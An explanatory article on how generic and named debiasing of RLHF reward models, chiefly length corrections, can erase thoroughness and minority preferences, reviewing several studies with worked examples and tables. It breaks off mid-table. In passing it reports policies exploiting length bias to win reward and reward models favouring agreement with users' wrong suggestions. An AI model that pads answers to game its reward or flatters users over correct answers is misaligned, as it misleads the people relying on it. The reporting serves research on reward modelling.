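# How generic debiasing of reward models erases minority preferences and partly genuine features

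## Reward models and the three ways of removing a bias nobody has named

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and an answer and estimates, as a single number, how much people would like the answer. Developers train it on preference pairs, each made up of two answers to the same prompt and a label showing which one a person preferred. They use its scores to train a language model or select among its answers, which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces the modern form to work from 2017 in which people chose between clips of agents playing Atari games. The developers of ChatGPT, Claude and Llama later applied it to language models.

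Preference pairs reflect patterns that the people labeling them didn't intend. Longer answers tend to win, partly because they contain more and partly because they only look thorough, and a reward model learns both. Debiasing means removing the unwanted patterns. Engineers often target a bias that somebody has noticed, but they can also apply a general rule about what biases look like and remove whatever fits it. This risks removing things people value that also fit the rule.

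### From preference pairs to a trained policy

Most reward models rest on the Bradley-Terry model, a rule for paired comparisons. It makes the probability of preferring answer A to answer B depend only on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Training minimises the loss −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), averaged over all pairs. If two answers score 2.0 and 1.0, the model predicts that a person prefers the higher-scoring one with probability σ(1) = 0.73. The loss is 0.31 if the person chose that answer. If they chose the other, the loss is 1.31 and the training step pushes the two scores nearly three times as hard. Scores of 102 and 101 would give the same prediction, because it depends only on the difference between the scores.

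The loss doesn't depend on why people preferred an answer. Suppose a reward model could see only length, and the longer answer won 70% of the pairs. The loss is lowest when the model scores the longer answer ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85 points, higher. That gap is the same whether people wanted the detail or were skimming.

The language model that developers train on these scores is called the policy. Training usually aims to maximise the average score minus a penalty, with strength β, for drifting from the starting model. The best policy under this objective multiplies the starting probability of each answer by e^(r/β), where r is the answer's score, and rescales. Small differences in score can therefore become large differences in how often the policy gives each answer. In the Bradley-Terry model, a lead of 0.2 points means that the higher-scoring answer is preferred 55% of the time, but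 with β = 0.1, a policy that started out equally likely to give either of two answers ends up giving the higher-scoring one 88% of the time. A simpler way to use the scores is best-of-N sampling, which generates N answers and keeps the one with the highest score.

### Spurious, genuine and partly genuine features

*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) gives a usable test for what counts as a bias. The test uses a list of measurable features of answers, such as length, politeness and hedging, and a true reward, which is how good an answer really is. A feature is spurious if, for a given prompt and with all the other features held fixed, the expected true reward does not depend on it. Otherwise the feature is genuine ("structurally relevant" is the paper's term).

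Whether a feature counts as spurious or genuine depends on which other features are on the list. Suppose every useful point in an answer takes thirty words and is worth one unit, while padding is worth nothing. If the list contains both length and the number of useful points, length is spurious, because at a fixed number of points any extra words are padding. With the same answers and the same tastes, length becomes genuine if the list omits the number of points, because longer answers contain more points on average. The test also needs answers that differ in only one feature. Lamparth and colleagues concede that this is a fragile assumption for text, since a very short answer has no room for many exclamation marks.

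Length is the standard example of a partly genuine feature, a measurable property that mixes something people value with something they do not. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, studied language models acting as judges. They split the quality of an answer into desirability, which covers things like correctness and consistency and does not depend on length, and information mass, which grows with length. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, point out that annotators often have instructions to choose the more informative answer. Informative answers are longer, but hedging and flattery affect length too. The two-way test has no class for such a mixture and will generally classify length as genuine. *One Bias After Another* (2026) proposes a more careful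 target than ignoring length altogether, which is that length should make no difference to the score when the correctness of the answer is fixed.

The difficulty is older than reward models. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) compares a director's name in a film review with the word "not". The name scores low on both the probability of necessity, the chance that changing a feature would change the label, and the probability of sufficiency, the chance that adding it would produce the label. "Not" scores high on necessity but low on sufficiency, so a model should use it but never rely on it alone. Joshi and colleagues call both features spurious, although only the name would be spurious under the test of Lamparth and colleagues.

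All of this assumes a single true reward, but users differ. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, 2025) give each type of user a separate reward function and take the average across users as the natural target for a single policy. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) uses the same target. Shirali and colleagues also prove that, under weak conditions, only a weighted sum of the types' rewards gives a well-defined problem. A rule such as "maximise the reward of the worst-off type" fails because comparisons fix each type's scores only up to a constant, and adding a constant to one type's scores can change which type is worst off.

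The average over users is a sensible target, but it can hide strong preferences. In an example from the same paper, three equally common types of reader judge summaries. One type gives a long summary 4 and a short one 0, another does the opposite, and the third gives both 0. (The example also has a medium summary, which is omitted here.) Long and short both average 1.33, so the choice between them is spurious by the average, although two in three readers care about it a lot. A minority preference that survives averaging can still be faint. If one user in ten values a quality at one point and the others are indifferent, the pooled data split about 52 to 48. The reward model usually can't tell who made which choice, a case of what *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) calls hidden context. Below, "true reward" means the average over users unless a group is named.

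### Three generic priors

In general, no algorithm can find the spurious features from the preference pairs alone. *ZIN* (2022) proves that for any distribution of inputs and labels produced by one process, some other process yields the same distribution with different features in the spurious role. In a set of coloured digits, for instance, the shape could be the signal and the colour spurious, or the reverse, and more data of the same kind will not show which. A method that names no bias therefore needs an assumption from outside the data, and the methods considered here draw on three.

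A simplicity prior treats ease of learning as the mark of a bias. Tiwari and Shenoy's "feature sieve" is an example: Tiwari and Shenoy (2023), in *Overcoming Simplicity Bias in Deep Networks using a Feature Sieve*, suppress whatever a network computes easily in its lower layers, without knowing which features are spurious. *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias* (2023) groups examples by the network's output early in training and then rebalances the groups. The most sweeping version comes from *Competency Problems* (2021), which holds that in complex language tasks every simple correlation between an input feature and the label is spurious. These ideas grew up in image and text classification, and there is a real regularity behind them. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves that a network learns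 the spurious feature faster at first if β_s(2α − 1) > β_c, where β_s and β_c are the strengths of the spurious and the core feature and α reflects how often the spurious one agrees with the label. But the theorem starts from a feature already known to be spurious and concludes that the network learns it early. The prior needs the converse. No term in the inequality measures value, so a strong and common feature that people do care about can satisfy it equally well. Replying in the user's own language is easy to recognise and nearly everyone wants it. (One can also use simplicity the other way round and trust the simplest reward function that fits the labels, in which case the exceptions are at risk.)

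A compression prior assumes that a bias is information the model does not need to predict the label. It usually takes the form of an information bottleneck, which *InfoRM* (2024) claims to have introduced to RLHF. The reward model compresses each input into an internal code, and training maximises the information the code holds about the label minus a weighted penalty for the information it holds about the input. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) describes the effect as filtering out whatever is irrelevant to preference. But the penalty can also remove rare qualities that people care about, as an idealised example shows. A feature that varies in every pair and agrees with the label nine times in ten takes one bit to store and provides 0.53 bits about the label. A feature that matters in only 2% of pairs, but decides all of those, takes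 about 0.16 bits per pair to store and provides 0.02. With a penalty of 0.2 per stored bit, the information gained exceeds the penalty for the common feature but not for the rare one, however much people care about the rare one when it comes up. The same trade-off favours keeping a bias that predicts the labels well. Li and colleagues object that the bottleneck does not act on the biased attributes themselves, so it cannot guarantee their removal.

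Cross-source invariance methods treat a feature as a bias if it doesn't predict preferences the same way in every dataset, domain or group. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to individual labelers. If one labeler's choices depend on hidden factors 1 to 4 and another's on factors 3 to 5, the method keeps only 3 and 4. Its guarantee assumes that every labeler relies on all the bias-free factors and that no spurious factor is common to all labelers. The method therefore discards a legitimate taste that only some labelers hold, along with their quirks, but keeps a bias toward long answers if everyone shares it. The first assumption also becomes harder to meet as the number of labelers grows. If each of fifty labelers independently has a 95% chance of weighing some quality, the chance that all of them do is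 about 8%. Some methods don't need predefined groups. *Improving Generalization of Alignment with Human Preferences through Group Invariant Learning* (2023) infers groups by searching for the division of the data that most violates invariance, then trains the policy to narrow the gap between them. That search could just as well find a real community with its own standards.

### Named corrections as evidence about generic ones

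A named correction targets a feature somebody has chosen. The simplest is a length penalty, which subtracts a fixed amount from the score for every hundred tokens (words or pieces of words). A refined version estimates how strongly the score depends on length in a fixed set of answers, the audit data, and subtracts the estimated effect. Li and colleagues instead penalise any statistical dependence, linear or not, between the model's prediction and a stated attribute. All of these methods require knowing what to look for. *DynaCF* (2026) criticises many existing methods for relying on shortcuts defined in advance or on fixed rules of thumb. A generic prior is appealing because it might catch a bias nobody thought of.

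Correcting a named bias makes a cleaner experiment than applying a generic prior, because we know what the correction removed. The results are still relevant to generic priors, because both methods treat a whole feature as either bias or value. A length penalty, for example, lowers the score of a useful paragraph as much as that of a padded one of the same length. Lamparth and colleagues observe that existing corrections for single biases work on whole features in this way, and that separating a feature's good and bad parts would require stronger assumptions or extra evidence, such as interventions or trusted labels. A generic prior that marks length as suspect has the same problem and provides no more information for solving it.

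Experiments with length penalties show what happens after a correction removes a partly genuine feature, but not how often a simplicity rule or a bottleneck would pick out that feature for removal. A generic method might also happen to find an internal factor that separates padding from substance better than a word count does. However, a developer who penalises length knows to check how the penalty affected thoroughness, while a generic method doesn't identify which features to check.

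### Preferences weakened, removed and reversed

Suppose users value thoroughness at one point, all else equal, and the reward model has learned this correctly. A correction can then do three kinds of damage, each with a different effect on the policy's behavior. The last column assumes two answers that were equally likely before training and a policy trained with β = 0.1.

| State of the preference | Lead of the thorough answer | Predicted preference for it | Policy gives it |
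|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 1.0 | 73% | over 99% |
| Weakened | 0.3 | 57% | 95% |
| Removed | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| Reversed | −0.5 | 38% | under 1% |

Weakening the reward model's preference for thorough answers can have almost no visible effect as long as nothing competes with that preference. But when the competing answer has a cheerful tone worth 0.4 points, the cheerful answer beats the thorough one, which won before the correction. If the correction removes the preference, the policy is as thorough as the starting model was. If it reverses the preference, the result is worse than if the reward model had never learned it, because training now pushes the policy away from thoroughness.

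Whether a weaker correction would help depends on what caused the damage. Lamparth and colleagues define overcorrection as a fall in the true reward of the policy's answers that isn't explained by the pressure moving to another spurious feature. They trace it to two causes. The first is a correction that is too large for a spurious feature, which can be fixed by scaling the correction down. The second is a correction that removes the valued part of a partly genuine feature, which scaling generally can't repair. For example, a half-strength length penalty keeps half the padding along with half the thoroughness.

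Measuring how debiasing affects a minority preference requires comparing the reward model's judgments with that minority's own choices, both before and after the correction. A pooled reward model may already have disagreed with those choices, so only the change in agreement can be attributed to debiasing.

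## Thoroughness and length when length is removed for every question alike

Hu and colleagues tested their split between desirability and information mass in controlled experiments. They estimated information mass with conditional entropy, which does not rise when an answer merely repeats itself. GPT-4 answered the 805 questions in AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a language model compares each answer with a reference answer. GPT-4 also wrote the references and judged the comparisons, so its ordinary answers score 50% by definition.

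Answers pasted three times over, and so longer but no more informative, won less than half the time. Answers full of broad, unrelated detail did far worse than ordinary ones with about the same amount of information. But when the instructions asked only for brevity, answers won 16% of the time, compared with 66% when they asked only for detail. A panel of 25 people with expertise in language models produced similar win rates, 11% and 62%. More content helped only up to a point, as GPT-4's win rate rose from 21% for answers under 200 words to 71% for those of 600 to 800 words, then fell to 67% for those of 800 to 1,000.

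AlpacaEval also has a length-controlled win rate, which fits a regression to the judge's choices and removes the part due to length, treating every question alike. Concise answers had an adjusted win rate of 35%, against 11% from the human panel. Answers written to be detailed, relevant and logical had 49%, against 67% from the panel. Hu and colleagues conclude that the adjustment is unreliable, but the comparison is a little unfair, because the adjustment is meant to remove the advantage of length and the panel was free to count it. They also had people compare the same answers with references of similar length, which gave win rates of 30% and 59%. Measured against these figures, most of the gap for concise answers disappears, but the adjusted score for the detailed answers is still almost 10 points too low.

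### Subtracting length from the score

A small example shows how this happens. Suppose the length of an answer is the sum of thoroughness T and padding P, which vary independently and have the same variance. People value only T. The reward model has learned T + 0.5P, so it credits thoroughness correctly but also gives padding half as much credit. A developer who sees only lengths and scores finds that each extra unit of length goes with 0.75 more points, the average of 1 and 0.5, and subtracts that amount:

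T + 0.5P − 0.75(T + P) = 0.25T − 0.25P.

The corrected score is uncorrelated with length, as intended, but its correlation with T has fallen from 0.89 to 0.71. Thoroughness now raises the score by only a quarter as much as before, and padding lowers it. A useful explanation that needs as many words of introduction and transition as words of substance adds nothing to the score.

A smaller correction of 0.5 points per unit of length would have left 0.5T, which ranks the answers perfectly. But the developer can't find that correction from lengths and scores alone, because a reward model that had learned 0.5T + P would have the same slope of 0.75. For that model, the full correction would leave −0.25T + 0.25P, which gives more thorough answers lower scores.

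*Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) applies this kind of subtraction to real reward models, using a flexible curve instead of a straight line. The method estimates the average score of answers of similar length and subtracts it from each answer's score. It needs no new labels or retraining, and it can process 300,000 answers in 30 seconds on one processor. The paper states that the method assumes the expected difference between two answers' true rewards is zero, whatever their lengths. This is false in the example, because longer answers are more thorough on average.

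Even so, when combined with a small length penalty in tests, the method raised the average score of 33 reward models by 3.11 points on RewardBench, a benchmark that checks whether a reward model picks the better of two answers. Four of the models lost accuracy, but none lost more than about a point. Scores can rise like this even when the method damages how a model treats thoroughness. Add to the example a third quality, correctness C, with the same variance as the others and no relation to length. People value C + 0.2T, and the reward model has learned C + 0.2T + P. Removing all linear dependence on length leaves C − 0.4T + 0.4P. Thoroughness now counts against an answer, but the correlation with what people value still rises from 0.71 to 0.79 because the model had rewarded padding so heavily.

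### Balancing the data and splitting the score

Developers can also remove length while training the reward model. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) did this by length balancing. They sorted preference pairs into ten-token bins by the difference in length between the two answers. Where the longer answer won more often than it lost, they discarded pairs it had won until its wins equaled its losses. Favoring the longer answer then doesn't improve a reward model's accuracy on the remaining pairs. But in some of the discarded pairs, the longer answer had won because it was more thorough.

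They tried this on WebGPT, a set of about 19,600 human comparisons of long answers to open questions. Among answers to the same prompt, the average correlation between score and length went from 0.72 to −0.13. Accuracy, the share of held-out pairs in which the model scores the human choice higher, fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely above chance. Always picking the longer answer would have been right 55.7% of the time. The loss of training data from balancing seems too small to explain the nine-point fall, because correcting an imbalance of that size requires removing only about a ninth of the pairs.

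On technical questions from Stack Exchange, accuracy fell from 70% to 61.9%, but language models used in place of human judges preferred the answers of the policy trained on the balanced reward model 57% of the time over those of the policy trained on the ordinary one. Its answers averaged 148 tokens instead of 257. In a third dataset, of conversations, the language models preferred the policy trained on the balanced model only 44% of the time.

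Another change to the data reduced the reliance on length without this drawback. Singhal and colleagues added pairs in which an answer to the prompt beats an answer taken from a different prompt. On WebGPT, this halved the correlation between reward and length and raised accuracy by a point. The extra pairs train the model to prefer answers that fit the question, without penalizing long answers.

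The other common method splits the score in two. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, give the reward model two final layers, called heads, that read the same internal representation of the prompt and answer. One head produces a quality score and the other a length score. Training combines three aims:

- The sum of the two scores should predict the human choices, under the usual Bradley-Terry loss.
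- The length score should correlate with the number of tokens as strongly as possible, and the quality score as little as possible.
- The weights of the two heads should be orthogonal, so that the heads draw on different directions in the representation.

Developers then discard the length head and train the policy on the quality score alone. The two heads separate what correlates with length from what doesn't, which is different from separating padding from substance. If the heads in the earlier example jointly learn T + 0.5P and the split is perfect, the length head learns 0.75(T + P) and the quality head learns 0.25T − 0.25P, the same result as subtraction.

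On OpenAssistant, a set of human-written and human-ranked conversations, the split lowered accuracy only slightly, from 70.1% to 69.2%, and nearly eliminated the correlation with length. Eight students also compared answers from policies trained with and without the method, and preferred the answers from policies trained with it. But *ODIN* matched the policies for average length before showing the students their answers, and the instructions listed "Efficiency and Brevity" among the criteria. This is a sensible way to test whether the content got better at a given length, though it can't show whether people missed the longer answers.

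### What the two corrections did on WebGPT

In *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) compared both corrections with an uncorrected reward model and with their own method, which adjusts how much length counts according to the prompt. They trained all four on WebGPT, starting from Vicuna-7B, an open language model. They split the pairs by whether people had chosen the longer or the shorter answer, and measured how often each model's preference differed from the human choice.

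| Reward model | Accuracy | Correlation with length | Failures where people chose the longer answer | Failures where people chose the shorter answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 62.2% | 0.51 | 19.5% | 64.2% |
| Length balancing | 59.1% | −0.11 | 44.3% | 37.2% |
| Two heads | 57.9% | −0.07 | 45.1% | 39.1% |
| Prompt-dependent | 63.2% | −0.02 | 30.5% | 46.6% |

The uncorrected model had a real length bias, since it got most pairs wrong when people preferred the shorter answer. Both uniform corrections removed much of that bias but lowered overall accuracy.

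Bu and colleagues then trained a policy on each reward model. GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, compared each policy's answers with those of the policy trained on the uncorrected reward model. Each cell below gives the percentages of wins, ties and losses against that policy, whose answers averaged 261 tokens.

| Policy | Average length | All prompts | Prompts where people had chosen the longer answer | Prompts where people had chosen the shorter answer |
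|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 198 | 16 / 34 / 50 | 12 / 36 / 52 | 20 / 32 / 48 |
| Length balancing | 125 | 25 / 30 / 45 | 20 / 24 / 56 | 30 / 36 / 34 |
| Two heads | 206 | 28 / 41 / 31 | 26 / 34 / 40 | 30 / 48 / 22 |
| Prompt-dependent | 228 | 37 / 35 / 28 | 40 / 30 / 30 | 34 / 40 / 26 |

Length balancing shortened answers far too much. Its policy wrote answers more than a third shorter than the starting model's and lost to the uncorrected policy by 45 to 25. The two-head policy roughly tied with the uncorrected one overall, but only because a loss on one group of prompts offset a win on the other.

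### Whether the lost accuracy was lost thoroughness

Bu and colleagues call the pairs in which people chose the longer answer "length-sensitive" and the rest "length-neutral". These labels depend only on which answer won, and nobody checked which questions called for detail. A rule that always picks the longer answer would never fail on the first group and would always fail on the second, while choosing at random would fail half the time on both. Any correction that weakens a preference for length therefore tends to raise failures in the first group, even if everything it removes is bias. Lamparth and colleagues cite the more than doubled failure rate in that group, along with the drop in accuracy, as evidence that uniform length suppression can remove informative content, but the failure rate is much weaker evidence of this than the drop in accuracy.

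Overall accuracy counts every pair, so its drop doesn't follow from the definition. Accuracy would have risen if length balancing had fixed more predictions than it broke. The published figures fit a test set in which people chose the longer answer about 59% of the time. If so, length balancing gained about 11 correct predictions per hundred pairs where people chose the shorter answer, and lost nearly 15 per hundred where they chose the longer one.

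The drop in accuracy may not be a loss of value, because the models may only have stopped using length as a shortcut. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, point out that when most of the chosen answers in a test set are the longer ones (58% in theirs), a model can raise its accuracy just by favoring length. The same applies to WebGPT. If people chose the longer answer 59% of the time, always picking the longer answer would do about as well as either of the uniformly corrected models. And if some of those people were skimming, their labels contain the bias that the correction is supposed to remove.

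Zhao and colleagues also report results that support removing length. They used conversations from a dataset collected by Anthropic, on which the two-head method left accuracy at 70.1% with one base model and raised it by more than a point with another. Their own method trains a small network to predict the reward from length alone, then trains the reward model to be uncorrelated with that prediction. This can capture a nonlinear length bias, and they found that the reward rose steadily up to about 100 tokens and then levelled off. The resulting reward model lost 0.4 points of accuracy with the first base model, but the policy trained on its choices wrote shorter answers and won 67% of comparisons with the starting model, against 62% for the policy trained on the uncorrected reward model's choices. They concede that people often want detail, and that it is still an open question whether human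 preferences are entirely independent of length.

The fall in accuracy on WebGPT shows that the corrections removed something that predicted people's choices, but not whether those choices were good. The policy results are better evidence on that question. The shorter two-head answers lost 40 to 26 on prompts where people had earlier chosen the longer answer, but won 30 to 22 where people had chosen the shorter one. GPT-4o, the judge, may well favour long answers, as GPT-4 did in the experiments of Hu and colleagues, but a bias that applied equally to all prompts would have hurt the two-head answers on both groups. The judge was comparing new answers, so the way Bu and colleagues sorted the old pairs doesn't guarantee this result either. The most likely explanation is that some questions need longer answers. However, Bu and colleagues give no error bars and compared only one checkpoint per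 method.

Asking people to judge again doesn't easily separate length bias from quality either. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), the better of two answers was also the longer one in 99.3% of pairs, so the researchers generated new versions that reversed which was longer and had the original annotators judge again. They concluded that this still couldn't separate the two, because the longer version may contain more useful analysis and rewriting an answer to hit a word count may change how good it is. Even explicit grading criteria don't remove the link between length and quality. Lamparth and colleagues report a case in which 90.2% of the weight in a grading rubric went to things an answer should contain, and answers that met more of those criteria tended to be longer.

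The loss also varies with the data. When Bu and colleagues tested on conversations from the Anthropic collection, the two uniform corrections lowered accuracy by 0.1 and 0.3 points. On Stack Exchange questions, they lowered it by more than six points. This fits the idea that length is more closely tied to what people want in some settings than in others, and it makes the results of Zhao and colleagues less contradictory than they first appear.

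### Letting the prompt decide how much length counts

The method that Bu and colleagues propose keeps the length score that the two-head approach throws away. It adds a third head, the prompt analyser, which reads only the question and outputs a weight for length. The final score is

score = quality(prompt, answer) + weight(prompt) × length score(prompt, answer).

Training pushes the quality and length scores apart as before. Each score must also predict the human choices on its own, and the combined score must predict them too. If longer answers tend to win for a certain kind of question, the analyser can reduce the loss by giving such questions a larger weight.

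Suppose a short answer has a quality score of 1.0 and a length score of 0, and a long one has 0.7 and 1.0. For a request such as "Explain to me like I'm five", where people are expected to want more detail, the analyser might give length a weight of 0.8. The long answer then wins by 1.5 to 1.0. For a specific question, such as what makes garlic spicy, a weight of 0.1 leaves the short answer ahead by 1.0 to 0.8. A uniform correction has to use the same weight for both requests.

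To check that the weights reflected how much human ratings depend on length, Bu and colleagues took comparisons from four Reddit forums, on academia, cooking, baking and legal advice. They lengthened the answers people had preferred and shortened the others, then did the reverse, and measured how much the reward model's accuracy changed. The two-head model's accuracy changed little in any forum. The prompt-dependent model's accuracy changed more in forums where human ratings depended more on length, though four forums are a small sample.

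The method isn't clearly better than leaving the bias alone. It was more accurate than both uniform corrections in every test, but the uncorrected model was more accurate still on Stack Exchange (60.7% to 59.1%) and with two other base models (64.5% to 63.3%, and 63.3% to 62.9%). Accuracy has the drawback that Zhao and colleagues describe, so these small deficits might be worth accepting for less padding. Bu and colleagues also found that length exploitation doesn't appear with every model and dataset, and *One Bias After Another* notes that some newer reward models have already been trained against length bias.

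The prompt-dependent method requires information that a generic prior lacks. Its designers had to identify length as the feature in question so that they could measure it in tokens and score it separately. They also had to suspect that its value changes with the question, and they needed enough labelled comparisons of each kind of question to learn how. A generic prior against easily learned features provides no basis for treating length differently in requests for explanations and requests for facts. It also produces no separate length score that could be used to restore length where it is useful.

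The method still doesn't distinguish thoroughness from padding. Where the analyser gives length a high weight, filler can raise an answer's score. If annotators skim more on some topics than on others, the analyser will learn that too, and weight length as if they preferred more detail on those topics. It also gives length the same weight for everyone who asks the same question, expert or beginner.

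Separating thoroughness from length within a single question takes a different kind of data. Kim, Oh and Lee (2025), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens*, rewrite answers to change either the length or the content while holding the other fixed. They change the length by adding or deleting filler, repeating sentences or paraphrasing, and the content by, for instance, removing details. If changing only the length reverses the reward model's ranking of a pair in more than half of the trials, they conclude that length was driving the preference. They then add a training pair in which the preferred answer, rewritten to the length of its rival, loses to that rival. They also train the model to prefer an original answer to a version of the same length with worse content.

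In the example with T and P, rewrites of the first kind supply the missing number. They change padding while holding thoroughness fixed, so the score moves by 0.5 per unit, and the developer learns to subtract 0.5 instead of 0.75. This works only if the rewriting leaves the answer's value unchanged. Kim and colleagues use an automatic classifier to check that the meaning has survived, but a sentence that repeats an earlier point in plainer words may be padding to one reader and the most useful part of the answer to another. The new labels come from the reward model's own reversals and the assumption that a preference which depends on length is a mistake, not from people comparing the rewritten answers.

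## Reward models and penalties that now punish long correct answers

The developers of several recent reward models curated their training data to stop long answers from winning too easily. *One Bias After Another* examined whether such models now ignore length or penalise it. The oldest of the five models it tested, from 2023, builds on the small language model DeBERTa and had no training against length bias. The other four, three from Skywork and one from the Allen Institute for AI (AllenAI), scored at or near the top of RewardBench 2.

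The questions came from GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, so correctness didn't depend on taste. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open language model, generated three answers to each question: an incorrect one averaging 184 words, a correct one averaging 171, and a longer rewrite of the correct one averaging 477. If length made no difference, a reward model would pick the correct answer over the incorrect one equally often whether the correct answer was short or long. The table shows how often each model picked the correct answer, before and after a repair described below.

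| Reward model | Concise correct answer | Long correct answer | Concise, after repair | Long, after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 45.8% | 46.6% |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 78.9% | 75.9% |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 84.5% | 81.4% |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 75.3% | 69.8% |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 81.9% | 75.5% |

The DeBERTa model couldn't distinguish correct answers from wrong ones of similar length, and it favoured longer answers. The newer models were biased against long answers. They preferred a wrong answer to a correct one in 29% to 44% of cases when the correct answer was long, compared with 15% to 25% when it was concise.

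*One Bias After Another* attributes the problem to efforts to remove length bias. This is plausible, but the experiment didn't include versions of the same models trained on uncurated data, so it can't rule out other causes. The rewriting may also have added mistakes to some of the long solutions. The newer models don't seem to penalize length in general. When a small language model wrote 64 answers to each GSM8K question, without instructions to pad them, the correlation between score and length among answers to the same question was between −0.02 and 0.03 for all four. The problem seems to arise when a solution is far longer than the question needs.

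### Removing one direction from the model's activations

The repair works inside the reward model. Before giving a score, a reward model turns the prompt and answer into a long list of numbers, the activation h, and the score is typically a weighted sum of these numbers. The researchers averaged the activations for long correct answers, subtracted the average for concise ones, and scaled the result to length one. This gives a direction p that separates long answers from short ones. They then removed each answer's component along it:

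h_new = h − (p · h)p.

Suppose a long answer lies three units further along p than a concise one, and the reward model subtracts 0.5 points per unit. The long answer loses 1.5 points, which the repair restores. If the model instead added 0.5 points per unit, the same operation would remove the bonus, so the repair works whether the bias penalizes or favors long answers.

The repair cut the gap between concise and long answers from 25 points to 6 for the AllenAI model, but only from 7.5 to 5.5 for Skywork Llama. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell only slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%. However, the instructions for the long rewrites asked for more explanation and thorough detail, so the direction captures thoroughness as well as padding. This hardly matters when the test is whether a maths answer is right. For open questions, the researchers fitted a new direction to AlpacaEval answers and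 used the repaired models for best-of-64 selection. The length-controlled win rate against the unrepaired models was above 50% for four of the five models, but only 46% for AllenAI's.

The same operation more obviously damages other partly genuine features. A model should agree with the user only when the user is right. On BigBench, a collection of varied reasoning tasks, Skywork Qwen 8B switched from a correct answer to a user's wrong suggestion 36.5% of the time. Removing the direction for agreement lowered this to 16%. But on questions the model had got wrong, the removal also lowered how often it accepted a user's correct suggestion, from 57% to 17%.

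Correcting for stated confidence can help one reward model and harm another. The researchers checked whether reward models preferred high stated confidence on questions they could answer correctly and low confidence on the rest. Removing the directions for confidence raised the correlation between preferring high confidence and answering correctly from 0.18 to 0.39 for Skywork Qwen 8B, but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for Skywork Llama. Removing them at half strength left Skywork Llama's correlation unchanged at 0.35.

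### A length penalty during training

These tests measure scores on fixed answers. Lamparth and colleagues trained a policy to see how a length penalty affects its behaviour. They started from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and their reward model was Skywork Llama, one of the models that had already marked down long maths solutions. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points per hundred tokens from the reward model's score, with four training runs at each setting.

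| Measure | No penalty | 4 points | 8 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer length in tokens | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Accuracy on MMLU (multiple-choice knowledge questions) | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA (factual questions without options) | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average confidence stated on TriviaQA | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Chance that a correct answer has higher confidence than a wrong one | 72% | 71% | 65% |

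The heavier penalty shortened answers by a sixth and lowered accuracy on TriviaQA by 15 points. Training without a penalty left accuracy and confidence about the same, so reinforcement learning alone doesn't explain the drop.

Lamparth and colleagues classify the result as a harmful shift from one bias to another, not as overcorrection, because the policy also became more confident as it became less accurate. They attribute this to the length penalty, which discourages hedging because hedging takes words, and to reward models already treating confidence as a sign of quality. *One Bias After Another* supports the second part of this explanation, finding that adding "I'm not entirely sure" to the correct answers lowered Skywork Llama's accuracy by 27 points on average.

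The explanation is plausible but incomplete. Stated confidence rose by only four points, and sounding surer doesn't by itself make a policy less accurate. Lamparth and colleagues didn't directly test whether the reward model relied more on confidence when scoring the new policy's answers. They also used only one policy, one reward model and one set of training prompts. The four-point drop in accuracy under the lighter penalty is within the margin of error, and the 95% interval under the heavier one runs from 29% to 52%. The experiment also doesn't measure lost thoroughness, since TriviaQA answers are usually only a few words long. But it suggests that a penalty can damage something with no obvious connection to length.

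Huang and colleagues, however, found that length corrections helped preserve general ability. They trained Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reinforcement learning stage. Each pair contained the highest- and lowest-scoring of five stored answers, according to a reward model. With uncorrected scores, training lowered the average result on eight benchmarks, in one case from 63.7 to 55.3. A length penalty and their own calibration, which subtracts the average score of answers of similar length, both reduced this loss. The calibration also raised length-controlled win rates by about 9.5 points for Llama and 7 for Gemma.

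Several differences between the experiments could explain the conflicting results. Five of the eight benchmarks are multiple-choice tests, including MMLU, which showed no damage in the other experiment either. None of the eight measures stated confidence. Choosing between five stored answers also optimizes the scores less strongly than 600 steps of reinforcement learning on new answers. Perhaps most importantly, Huang and colleagues used reward models they had found to strongly prefer long answers, while Skywork Llama came from a family already trained against that preference. A penalty that corrects the first kind of model can bias the second against long answers.

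A fixed penalty is also hard to set because reward models use different scales. Huang and colleagues subtracted 0.001 points per character from the scores of eight reward models and used each to rank 184 language models. The penalty usually brought the rankings closer to human rankings, but it made one reward model's ranking worse and didn't affect another's.

### Correcting across prompts or within them

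The calibration avoids the problem of scale by estimating the effect of length from each model's own scores. Lamparth and colleagues tested it on the five reward models from *One Bias After Another*, using 64 answers per prompt. When they pooled all AlpacaEval answers, the average absolute correlation between score and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037.

However, best-of-N sampling only compares answers to the same prompt. The correlations within prompts were quite different:

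| Reward model | AlpacaEval, before | AlpacaEval, after | GSM8K, before | GSM8K, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
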